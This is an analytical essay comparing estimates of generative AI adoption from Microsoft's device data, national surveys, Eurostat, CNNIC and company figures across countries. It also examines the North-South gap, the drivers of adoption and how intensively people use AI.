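The order of a survey's questions can change its results. The survey by Bick and colleagues used to skip the questions about use for anyone who said they had never heard of generative AI. In August 2025, the economists randomly assigned some respondents to this order and asked the others about use straight away. In the first group, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second, which also contained more users. The economists suspect that some people claimed not to know the term because they expected a shorter questionnaire. Reweighting the 2024 answers to correct for this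 added five to six percentage points, raising the late 2024 figure from about 40% to 45%. Even without the correction, the survey's figure would be about 1.5 times Microsoft's estimate.

Sampling could account for a few percentage points of the difference. Bick and colleagues put the same questions to a second online panel in December 2024 and got 40.7%, against 39.6% in their own survey before the correction. The close match rules out a problem specific to one panel, but online panels could still share a bias. Age makes even less difference. Microsoft includes 15- to 17-year-olds, who make up about 6% of the age group it covers. Leaving them out would probably lower its figure, because young people use AI more.

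Phone use is a more likely explanation, because Microsoft mostly infers it from computer use. Suppose its method assumes that Americans are as likely to use AI on a phone as on a computer. Its 26.3% estimate would then mean that about 14% use AI on each, with a small overlap. If the 14% for computers is right, 36% would have to use AI on a phone for the total to reach 45%. That is about two and a half times the phone figure implied by Microsoft's method, but it is conceivable for a product with a popular free app.

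*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) also reports a low figure from computer records. It analysed browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households that had agreed to let the measurement company Comscore track them. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of the households had *ever* used ChatGPT on those computers. This excludes use on phones and work computers, and the sample includes pensioners, so the figure should be lower than the survey's 32.3%.

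Blank and colleagues' results match those of surveys only loosely, although they call the two comparable. They found that 9.3% of households had used ChatGPT by the end of 2023, while the Pew Research Center found that 23% of adults had done so by February 2024. The difference may be due to devices missing from the data. Some people may also say they use AI when they have barely tried it, although Blank and colleagues point out that others may hide their use because they think it looks bad. Comparing people's survey answers with their phone records would help to separate these explanations.

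Surveys also disagree with each other when they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be true. A bank with 50,000 employees and a bakery with five each count once in a survey of firms, but the bank counts for far more in a share of the labour force.

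### Europe: the ranking changes too

Europe offers a better test because its national statistical offices survey people with the same questionnaire. In 2025 they surveyed around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU, in person, by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). They asked whether people had used generative AI tools in the previous three months to create content such as text, images, code or videos. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports in *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) that a third had.

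The table compares these results with Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025. The survey figures come from Eurostat, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) and Telegrafi's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others, which countries use the most generative AI*.

| Country | Eurostat survey | Microsoft | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 45.3% | +11 |
| Denmark | 48% | 26.6% | +21 |
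| Switzerland | 47% | 32.4% | +15 |
| Finland | 46% | 25.6% | +20 |
| Ireland | 45% | 41.7% | +3 |
| Netherlands | 45% | 36.3% | +9 |
| Greece | 44% | 17.7% | +26 |
| Belgium | 42% | 33.5% | +9 |
| Sweden | 42% | 31.2% | +11 |
| Spain | 38% | 39.7% | −2 |
| France | 37% | 40.9% | −4 |
| Germany | 32% | 26.5% | +5 |
| Poland | 23% | 26.4% | −3 |
| Bulgaria | 23% | 25.4% | −2 |
| Italy | 20% | 25.8% | −6 |
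| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 20% | 18.2% | +2 |
| Serbia | 19% | 19.7% | −1 |
| Romania | 18% | 15.3% | +3 |
| Turkey | 17% | 13.4% | +4 |

Norway is first and Romania and Turkey are last in both sources, but many of the countries in between rank differently. Greece drops from seventh in the survey to seventeenth in Microsoft's data, while France rises from eleventh to third. The rank correlation for the 19 countries is about 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Microsoft's data is therefore a fair guide to whether a European country has high or low adoption, but it doesn't reliably show which of two similar countries is ahead.

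Blending with the world average may explain why Microsoft's figures for Denmark and Finland are so low, but Misra and colleagues don't name the countries this affects most, so we can't check. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) warns that the survey question was new in 2025 and may have been translated and understood differently across countries.

Age range explains most of the cases where Microsoft's figure is higher than Eurostat's. Eurostat's survey includes people aged 65 to 74, only 7% of whom had used generative AI. They are about 15% of the population it covers, so leaving them out raises the EU figure from 33% to about 37%. The same adjustment would raise France's figure to 42%, slightly above Microsoft's estimate, and bring Poland's and Bulgaria's roughly level with Microsoft's. Italy's would still be lower than Microsoft's, at about 22%.

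The population-weighted average for the five largest EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) is about 31% in Eurostat's survey, or 35% without the oldest group, and 32% in Microsoft's data. So Microsoft's method doesn't halve adoption everywhere, and something else must be widening the gap in the US. The American survey may overstate use, because it relies on an online panel and asks about AI use with no time limit. The device data may also understate American use, for example if Americans use AI on their phones more than their other browsing suggests. Eurostat's figures may be too low as well, because its question asks about creating content, and people who only look things up with a chatbot may not count that.

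Whether the US is ahead of Europe in AI adoption depends on the source. Microsoft's figures put it well behind France and Spain and level with Germany. The surveys put it ahead of all three, with 48% of American adults using AI in early 2025.

Surveys of different groups can agree much more closely on how countries rank than on the percentages. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares a 2024 survey of workers' use of generative AI with a 2024 survey of firms' use of AI. Their results have a correlation of 0.87 across 31 European countries, which supports the order of the countries but not the percentages.

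The European Central Bank's survey of consumers in 11 eurozone countries gives a more recent figure for workers. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) reports that the share using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports a lower figure from the same survey because it counts only workers who use AI at least weekly.

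### China

The disagreement is even larger for China. The pooled 15.4% in Misra and colleagues' country table covers a rise in AI use from 8% to 20% of working-age people, or more than 195 million users, after DeepSeek's release. That implies a working-age population of about 975 million, so 15.4% would be 150 million people and 8% would be 78 million.

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes China's official internet statistics, counted 249 million generative AI users in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025. The later figure is 36.5% of the whole population. It would be 53% of the working-age population if every user were of working age, but CNNIC's internet statistics include children as young as six, so the working-age rate must be lower.

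| | Around the end of 2024 | Mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 78 million | 195 million | 2.5 times |
| CNNIC | 249 million | 515 million | 2.1 times |
| CNNIC ÷ Microsoft | 3.2 | 2.6 | |

As in the US, the two sources agree more closely on growth than on the level of use. Microsoft's figure for China is probably much too low, because its data from parts of the country is thin and its product list leaves out Doubao, Kimi and Tencent's Yuanbao, all popular Chinese chatbots. CNNIC's figure may be somewhat too high if it includes people who tried a chatbot once and never went back. By either count, China has more AI users than any other country. Even Microsoft's 195 million is well above its own estimate for India, which comes to about 140 million people.

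### Kenya, Nigeria and India

Surveys in poorer countries often reach only people who are online. The Kenyan survey with the 97.5% result is one of them, whereas Microsoft's 7.8% covers all working-age Kenyans. To compare the two, we need to allow for people who are offline:

share of all people who use AI = share of online people who use AI × share of people online

Misra and colleagues' table implies that about 36% of Kenyans are online. If 97.5% of them use AI and nobody else does, the national rate is 35%. That is still more than four times Microsoft's figure, so the survey's omission of people without internet access explains only part of the gap.

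The 97.5% figure seems too high even for Kenyans who are online. In Europe, young people use AI the most, and even in the leading countries (Greece, Estonia and Czechia) only a little over four in five of them use it, according to data.europa.eu. The Kenyan survey may have used a broader definition of AI, or its respondents may have been unusually keen on technology. Kenya's true figure is probably between 8% and 35%, so we can't tell whether it is below 10%.

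The same formula shows how many online people would have to use AI for a country to reach 10%.

| Country | Share of people online | Microsoft's estimate for all working-age people | Share of online people needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 71% | 14.2% | 14% |
| Nigeria | 39% | 8.7% | 26% |
| Kenya | 36% | 7.8% | 28% |
| Burundi | 12% | 6.4% | 86% |
| Uganda | 10% | 6.4% | More than 100% |

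The claim that adoption is below 10% is less certain in countries with more internet users. Kenya and Nigeria could easily be above 10%, since only about a quarter of their online population would need to use AI. Burundi, where hardly anyone is online, is almost certainly not above 10%. Uganda can't be either, unless its internet figure is out of date or many people there use AI through someone else's device.

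If Microsoft's estimates were too low everywhere by the same factor that separates its US estimate from the US survey, only four of the 59 economies it put below 10% in early 2025 would still be below 10%: Cambodia, Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. The European comparison gives no reason to expect the same factor everywhere, but it does show a gap of this size in Greece.

### Website traffic and company data

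Other sources cover many countries but don't try to count people. The World Bank's ranking by visits, for example, uses website traffic data from the analytics company Semrush, and the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses similar data from Similarweb.

The gap between rich and poor countries looks wider in web traffic data than in Microsoft's data. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI sites in March 2024, according to the World Bank work cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026). These countries have about 8% of the world's people, so their visits per person were less than an eighth of the world average. In Microsoft's data a year later, most of them had adoption rates of 5% to 9%, or roughly half the world average. Both could be right if AI users in poor countries use it less often than users elsewhere. Microsoft's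 method also raises the estimates for countries with very few computers.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish country data about their own products. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, compare these with Microsoft's estimates:

| Source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Use of Claude per 100,000 working-age people, from one week in February 2026 | Everyone who uses only other products |
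| OpenAI Signals | A country's rank by its share of ChatGPT messages, adjusted for population, in 2025 | The size of the gaps between ranks |
| Microsoft | Estimated share of working-age people who used any of 19 products in early 2026 | How often they used them |

Surveys, device data and company data cannot replace one another. If a small group of programmers in a country used Claude all day, the country could rank high in Anthropic's index even if most of its people had never tried AI. A country could also rise in OpenAI's ranking because its existing users sent more messages.

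Murugan and colleagues tested whether the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft follow the mix of jobs in each country. They scored countries by how much of their work AI could speed up, from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. This score accounts for 77% of the variation between countries in Anthropic's data (on a logarithmic scale), 81% in OpenAI's ranks and 61% in Microsoft's rates. In all three datasets, adoption is therefore higher in countries with more office work, which are mostly richer, but the datasets differ on how much higher. An increase of 0.10 in the score goes with 12 times as much use of Claude per person, whereas in Microsoft's data it goes with adoption only about 20 percentage points higher.

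### Checking the world total

Microsoft's world figure for the first half of 2025 is roughly consistent with OpenAI's count of its users. The world has about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's adoption rate of 15.1% comes to about 800 million users. About 150 million of them were in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, which leaves 650 million elsewhere. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from almost 350 million in late 2024 to around 700 million in July 2025. For both sources to be right, however, few people outside China can have used only other products.

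Microsoft's and OpenAI's figures fit less well now. Microsoft's 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026 comes to about a billion people. Even if China's rate were still only 20%, about 800 million of them would be outside China, while ChatGPT alone had between 900 million and a billion weekly users. For the figures to match, about 15% of ChatGPT accounts would have to be duplicates, even if nobody used only Gemini, Claude or Meta AI. Users under 15 or over 64 could explain some of the gap, because OpenAI counts them and Microsoft doesn't.

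OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users also grew much faster than Microsoft's estimate of AI users. Some of ChatGPT's growth may come from people who used to visit once a month and now visit every week, which would raise OpenAI's count but not Microsoft's.

Surveys suggest a higher total for 2025 as well. They imply about 105 million users in the US, 110 million in the EU and, on CNNIC's count, 515 million in China. Together that is 730 million, compared with roughly 290 million in Microsoft's data for the same places. Using the surveys for these places and Microsoft's estimates for everywhere else raises the world total from 800 million to about 1.2 billion. Most of the increase comes from China, so the result depends heavily on CNNIC's figure. The total also includes occasional users, so it isn't a count of weekly users.

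The Report's figure of 700 million *weekly* users is close to the lowest total these sources allow. In the American survey, about 18% of users had not used AI in the previous week. If the same share applied worldwide, Microsoft's estimate of 800 million users in the first half of 2025 would equal about 650 million weekly users, and its higher estimate for the second half would equal about 700 million. Every other combination of sources gives a higher total.

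The sources also agree that adoption is rising and is higher on average in rich countries than in poor ones. They disagree on whether more than half of Americans use AI, whether the French use it more than Americans do, and whether Kenya and Nigeria are below 10%. A survey that also reaches people offline and asks about a fixed period would be better suited to settling those questions.

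## Why adoption differs between countries, and whether the gap is growing

On the Report's page of key developments, Bengio and colleagues call AI adoption "highly uneven across regions", but they don't say there whether the differences are growing. Microsoft has said in every update since then that the gap is growing, but whether it is depends on how one measures it.

### Points and ratios

There are two common ways to compare adoption in two places:

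gap in percentage points = higher rate − lower rate

ratio = higher rate ÷ lower rate

The first shows how many more people in every hundred use AI in the place that is ahead. The second shows how many times likelier a person there is to use it. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did for the United States and Laos in Microsoft's estimates:

| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
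|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Laos | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Gap | 20.3 points | 23.5 points |
| Ratio | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Adoption rose by 31% in Laos and 19% in the US, so the ratio of US to Laotian adoption fell. But the gap in percentage points grew, because the US started from a much higher rate. Whether the gap is growing therefore depends on which measure is used.

### The Global North and the Global South

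According to RYT9, Microsoft compares the Global North (wealthy industrial countries such as the US, Japan, South Korea and Israel) with the Global South (developing countries). The first three rows below come from Microsoft and the last from RYT9. The ratios are calculated from the rates.

| Period | North | South | World | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
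| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown from each period to the next, by 2.8 points in total. The ratio has risen only slightly. Rounding can't fully explain the rise, but all of it came at the start of 2026, when Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures.

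Microsoft's comparisons of adoption growth in the North and South are true only in percentage points. In January 2026, Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North "grew nearly twice as fast" as in the South. The North had gained 1.8 points and the South 1.0, but both had grown by about 8% relative to their starting levels. In May, the company wrote "more than twice as fast" for gains of 2.8 and 1.3 points, which were relative increases of 11% and 9%. In the second quarter of 2026, both had relative growth of about 5%.

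An earlier publication, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, used the ratio instead and put AI use in the North at "roughly double" that in the South. The ratio was 1.75 when the series began and is 1.78 in the latest figures, so comparing the latest ratio with "roughly double" could wrongly suggest that the gap has narrowed.

The world adoption rate of 15.1% is much closer to the South's 13.1% than to the North's 22.9% because most people live in the South. These rates imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age population and that about two thirds of AI users are in the South. Roughly 200 million people started using AI between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and about 130 million of them are in the South.

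A Global North that small cannot include China, so China must be counted in the Global South. If China's true adoption rate in early 2025 was double Microsoft's disputed estimate, the South's rate was nearly 17% and the gap between North and South was only about 6 percentage points.

### Whether a widening gap is normal

A growing gap in percentage points may only mean that a technology is young. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain, which produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose two regions follow the same curve, but one is always a stage behind. In the next table, the number of users per non-user doubles at each stage.

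| Stage | Region ahead | Region behind | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% | 5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 20% | 11% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 33% | 20% | 13 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 33% | 17 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 67% | 50% | 17 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 80% | 67% | 13 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 89% | 80% | 9 | 1.1 |

The second region never falls further behind in time, but the gap in adoption rates more than triples before it starts to close. The North, at 28.8% adoption, is still on the part of the curve where the gap should be widening.

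If the South were following the same adoption curve as the North, the ratio of the North's adoption rate to the South's would be falling, but it isn't. In the first half of 2025, the North had 0.297 users for every non-user and the South had 0.151, about half as many. On the same curve, the South would still have had about half as many a year later. Its adoption rate would then have been 17.0% in the second quarter of 2026, and the gap would have been 11.8 percentage points. The actual figures were 16.2% and 12.6 points. The gap grew by 2.8 points, of which about 2.0 would be expected if both regions were on the same curve. The other 0.8 points, or about 34 million users, mean that the South has fallen slightly further behind.

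This calculation assumes that nearly everyone in both regions will use AI eventually. If large parts of the South stay offline, its adoption curve will flatten earlier and the gap may never close, but a year of data is not enough to tell whether that will happen.

### Income and office work

Adoption rises with income. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and GDP per head. But there are large exceptions. Japan's income per head is more than seven times Jordan's, but 16.7% of working-age people used AI in Japan, compared with 25.4% in Jordan. In Vietnam, where income per head is less than a quarter of Romania's, the share was 21.2%, compared with 15.3% in Romania.

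Adoption in most rich countries was between 25% and 45%, which led Misra and colleagues to suggest that it might have a ceiling under current conditions. Ireland, France and Norway were all close to 50% by the second quarter of 2026, so if there was a ceiling, it has since risen.

Microsoft's reliance on computer counts doesn't fully explain the correlation with income. Murugan and colleagues scored each country on how much of its work AI could speed up. These scores also predict Anthropic's and OpenAI's data on their own users, and income accounts for 77% of the variation in the scores.

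The share of people in white-collar jobs is a much simpler measure, and it predicts adoption even better than the score does. It also explains 91% of the variation in the score. Once Murugan and colleagues controlled for white-collar work and income, their score added almost nothing to the prediction of adoption. To predict which countries will use AI most, one therefore mainly needs to know their income and share of white-collar workers, and the detailed list of tasks AI can do helps little.

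Office work, meaning managerial, professional, technical and clerical jobs, makes up 61% of employment in the US, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in agriculture. Office workers have more obvious uses for a chatbot than farmers do. But they also tend to have more schooling, better internet access and their own computer, so the correlation between office work and AI use doesn't show that the job leads them to use AI. Microsoft's data may also overstate the link, because its method starts from Windows computers and so covers office workers best. The study has no scores for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia.

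### Internet access

Someone without internet access can't use ChatGPT, whatever their job. Microsoft's report on the first quarter of 2026 sets AI use beside three things that people need first:

| | North | South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| AI use | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

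These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that raising internet access in the South to the North's level would close about half of the gap. In the South, AI users equal 23% of the people who are online (15.4 ÷ 65.7). If 90.1% of people there were online and the same 23% of them used AI, adoption would be 21.1%, and the gap would fall from 12.1 points to 6.4. The other half exists because people who are already online use AI less in the South than in the North, where the equivalent figure is 31%.

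Misra and colleagues give access a larger role. Of the 111 economies that have their own estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet access had only 9% of working-age people using AI, compared with 17% across all 111. Among people who are online, however, the rate was higher in those 15 economies (23%) than in the others (20%). Counting only people who are online raises the rate from 12% to 34% in Zambia and from 10% to 33% in Pakistan. The researchers concluded that the main barrier in these countries is "access, not a lack of demand among those already online".

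The three-point lead of the 15 least connected economies depends on weighting by population and on including Pakistan. A simple average of the rates in the paper's country table gives about 21% for those 15 economies and 23% for the others, which reverses the order. Weighting by population gives results close to the published ones, so the published figures are probably weighted that way. But Pakistan has more than a third of the people in the 15 economies, and one of the highest rates. Without Pakistan, the group's weighted average is about 18%, below the 20% elsewhere. A fairer summary is that people who are online in poorly connected countries use AI about as much as people who are online in the rest of the world, most of whom live in middle-income countries such as India and China.

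Comparing AI use only among people who are online still favours poorly connected countries. If only a third of a country's people are online, they are likely to be its richest, best educated and most urban third, whereas the average for a fully connected country also includes farm workers and people who left school at 12. Suppose 20% of people in a fully connected country use AI, and all of them belong to its best-off third. Then 60% of that third use AI, compared with 34% of connected Zambians, even though Zambia has the higher rate among everyone online.

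The same problem affects forecasts of what better access would achieve. If all Zambians were online and used AI as much as those who are online now, adoption would be 34%. If the newcomers were half as likely to use it, adoption would be 23%, and if a quarter as likely, 17%. Misra and colleagues accept that newly connected people may have weaker digital skills or poorer connections, and recommend teaching digital skills as well as extending networks. All three results are well above the current 12%, so the case for extending internet access in Zambia doesn't depend on new internet users being as likely to use AI as existing ones.

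Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. About 34% of Zambians are online, so if the national estimate is one point too high, the connected rate is three points too high. Uganda's 66%, which rests on an imputed estimate, is an extreme case. In addition, the AI rate covers people aged 15 to 64, while the internet rate covers people of all ages. Small children are seldom online, which lowers the internet rate and makes the connected rate too high, particularly in countries with many children.

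Lack of internet access doesn't explain low adoption in other countries. About nine in ten people are online in Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Thailand, according to the same table, but only 5.7%, 7.6% and 9.1% of working-age people there, respectively, used AI in the first half of 2025.

### Language and culture

People who are online may still find little use for a chatbot that works badly in their language or has little information about where they live. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% about everyday Ethiopian culture. Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) also reports that weaker performance in languages other than English is slowing the spread of AI.

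The Ethiopian result shows that the product is worse for Ethiopians, but it doesn't show how much this affects adoption. Ethiopia is also poor and has few office workers, which may also limit adoption. A student in Addis Ababa who wants help with algebra may not care whether the chatbot knows local customs.

Language can't explain the large differences in adoption between Spain, Colombia and Nicaragua. People in all three countries can use the same chatbots in Spanish, but adoption rates in early 2025 were 39.7% in Spain, 20.4% in Colombia and 10.0% in Nicaragua.

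Changes over time also help show whether language affects adoption. A country's income and internet access change little in the few months after a model improves in its language, so a sudden rise in adoption during that time is more informative than a comparison between countries. Microsoft makes this argument about South Korea and Japan. South Korea's rate rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. It rose by another 6.4 points in the first quarter of 2026, the most among the 25 leading economies.

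In Japan, adoption rose by 3.4 points in the same quarter, to 22.5%, and reached 24.7% in the next, according to 凤凰网. Microsoft describes the first rise as more than three times the global pace, but its own global figure rose by 1.5 points, so Japan's rise was a little over twice as large. Microsoft cites scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, as evidence that AI models' better Japanese helped. OpenAI's models answered 50% of the questions correctly in Japanese in 2023 and 80% in August 2024. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored at least 85% in both Japanese and English in August 2025.

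The timing fits only loosely. OpenAI's models had already made most of their progress on the first test by August 2024, but Japanese adoption was still low in the first half of 2025. It rose sharply only in early 2026, about half a year after GPT-5's release. People may need time to notice that a product has improved, but with a delay that long, many other things could have caused the rise.

Microsoft also extends the argument to Asia as a whole, which has 12 of the 15 economies where adoption grew fastest. It cites rising scores on MMMLU, a version of the test in 14 languages. Those languages include Korean and Japanese but not Thai, Mongolian, Lao or Khmer, although Thailand, Mongolia, Laos and Cambodia are all among the 15. Thailand came second, with a rise of 36% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Models may well have improved in Thai too, but MMMLU doesn't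 measure this. MMMLU does include Swahili, but in Kenya, where many people speak it, adoption rose by only 11%.

Better language support is probably one of several causes. For South Korea, Microsoft also credits government policy and popular new consumer features. According to Digital Today, Microsoft's report attributes Asia's growth to other factors too, including long-term investment in digital infrastructure, national AI strategies and consumers' openness to new technology. All of these were present at once in South Korea, so its figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

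### New products

The clearest sudden change was in China, where the adoption rate rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its chatbot. The chatbot was also free in the United States and reached the top of Apple's app store there within days, but the American rate stayed at around 25%. Most Americans who wanted a chatbot already had ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so DeepSeek filled a larger gap there.

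Some of the Chinese rise may not be real, because Microsoft doesn't track Doubao or Kimi, so anyone who switched from either to DeepSeek would have looked like a new user. But the official Chinese count of AI users also roughly doubled in the first half of 2025, so most of the growth was probably real.

Microsoft argues that DeepSeek has had a similar effect in other places that American companies serve poorly. It names Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, along with China, as the countries where DeepSeek is strongest. Russia, Iran and Belarus were among the 15 economies where adoption grew fastest up to March 2026, with rises of 25% to 31%. That fits the argument, although Microsoft has limited data from Russia and Iran. Adoption was still below 10% in Russia, Belarus and Cuba in early 2026, even though more than nine in ten Russians are online. A free chatbot had been available for over a year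 by then, so a lack of products can't fully explain the low adoption.

DeepSeek's use is two to four times as high in Africa as elsewhere, according to Microsoft figures reported by The Decoder. Microsoft attributes this partly to promotion and to partnerships with companies such as Huawei. But this doesn't necessarily mean that more Africans use AI, since some DeepSeek users may have switched from ChatGPT, and even a free chatbot requires a device and an internet connection.

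## How often and for what people use AI

Adoption rates don't show intensity of use: how often people use AI, for how long and for how much of their work.

Two countries with 10 million working-age people each could both have an adoption rate of 40%, even if all four million users in one use AI every day and those in the other use it one day a month.

| | Daily users | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
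| Adoption rate over a month | 40% | 40% |
| People who use AI in a given week | 4 million | about 930,000 |
| People who use AI on a given day | 4 million | about 130,000 |
| Days of use per month, all users together | 120 million | 4 million |

Microsoft's measure counts anyone who visits at least once in a period, so it would rank the two countries equal even though people in the first use AI on 30 times as many days. A weekly count would put the first country about four times higher.

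Several of the Report's concerns depend on how heavily people use AI. The Report cites studies that link frequent use of AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional conversation) with loneliness, and a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. We can infer little from either finding about people who use AI once a month for simple tasks such as looking up a recipe.

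### What people send to ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is an average of about 26 messages per user each week, or fewer than four a day. Use was uneven, with people under 26 sending nearly half of all messages from adults, and people who signed up early sending more than those who joined later.

Use outside work grew much faster than use for work in the year to June 2025:

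| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| For work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Not for work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

The number of weekly users grew about 3.5-fold over roughly the same year, from 200 million to 700 million. Messages per user therefore rose from around 16 to 26 a week. Work messages grew only about as fast as the number of users, so almost all of the increase per user came from non-work messages.

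The fall in the work share of messages doesn't mean that people stopped finding AI useful at work. The figures exclude OpenAI's business plans, where most messages are presumably about work. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that people now do much of their AI-assisted programming in separate coding tools. The work share fell mainly because existing users changed what they did, and much less because newcomers had different habits.

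An AI model sorted the messages because the researchers did not allow anyone to read them. It judged whether each message was likely to be part of someone's job, so homework presumably counts as non-work. About 10% of all messages ask for tutoring or teaching.

The largest categories of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were practical guidance (29%), seeking information (24%) and writing (24%). Writing made up 40% of work messages. About two thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text that the user supplied. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but that is still about 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week.

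Using AI outside work adds little to productivity statistics, though people may value it highly. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion more to American consumers in 2024 than they paid for it.

### How much people use AI at work

In the published version of their US survey, Bick and colleagues report that 10% of employed people used generative AI every workday in late 2024, and another 17% used it on some workdays. They estimate that people used AI during 1% to 7% of all work hours. In an earlier version, they reported 9% for daily use and 1% to 5% of work hours. Both versions describe late 2024, so the higher figures reflect a revision, not growth in use.

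If the 27% who used AI in a given week accounted for all of those hours, they used it for between 4% and 26% of their working time, or about 1.5 to 10 hours of a 40-hour week. Respondents said that AI saved them time equal to 1.4% of all work hours, or about two hours a week for each weekly user, though people may not be good at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

More workers have started using AI since then, but the typical user does not seem to use it much more often. Allen gives the survey's results for November 2025 and the change over the previous year:

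| Share of US workers | November 2024 | November 2025 | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for work | 31.0% | 40.7% | 31% |
| Used it at least once last week | 26.3% | 35.2% | 34% |
| Used it every day last week | 9.1% | 12.0% | 32% |

Daily users were about 29% of all users in both years. The pattern is similar when use outside work is included. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (updated November 2026) puts overall adoption at 62% of US adults in May. Nearly 90% of users use AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. In 2024, 82% used it weekly and 23% daily. About 15% of US adults now use AI daily, up from 9% in 2024, mainly because there are more users.

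A survey by the polling company Gallup suggests a different pattern in the workplace, with existing users using AI more often but few new people starting. *Has AI Use Reached an Inflection Point, or Not?* (2026) reports that daily use rose from 10% to 12% of US employees in the last quarter of 2025, and use at least a few times a week rose by three points to 26%. The share who used AI at least a few times a year did not change, and 49% said they never used it in their job. However, a change of two or three points in one quarter is weak evidence.

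Even business executives often use AI only briefly. Allen reports that in a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 35% of executives said they personally used AI for up to an hour a week, and 29% for one to five hours.

Bengio and colleagues report that 30% of US workers used AI at work in late 2024 and 46% half a year later, citing a survey by Hartley and colleagues. The quarterly tracker by Bick, Blandin and Deming starts at nearly the same level, 31.0%, but had reached only 35.1% by the second quarter of 2025 and 45.2% a year after that. The Stanford lab notes that Hartley and colleagues now find a fall in use at work, while the other two surveys it follows, including Gallup's, show it still rising towards 50%. A jump of 16 points in about six months therefore looks doubtful, although the long-term rise does not.

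### Sector rates that count firms

The Report's sector figures, which range from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, are shares of firms, not workers. They come from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), which used a US Census Bureau survey that ran from September 2023 to February 2024. The figures were two years old when the Report came out.

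The survey asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, so a builder whose office manager wrote emails with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. The sector rates also leave out companies that operate in more than one sector, many of which are large.

Bonney and colleagues also weighted the firms by employment, which gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI. This raises the rate to 22.3% in the information sector and 1.9% in construction. This share differs from the share of workers who use AI themselves, since a firm may use it in only one department. Allen's figures for late 2025 show how large the difference can be. The manufacturing figures below are calculated from the changes Allen reports.

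| Sector | Firms that use AI | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | about 40% |

A reader who took the Report's sector rates as rates for workers would greatly underestimate how many people use AI at work.

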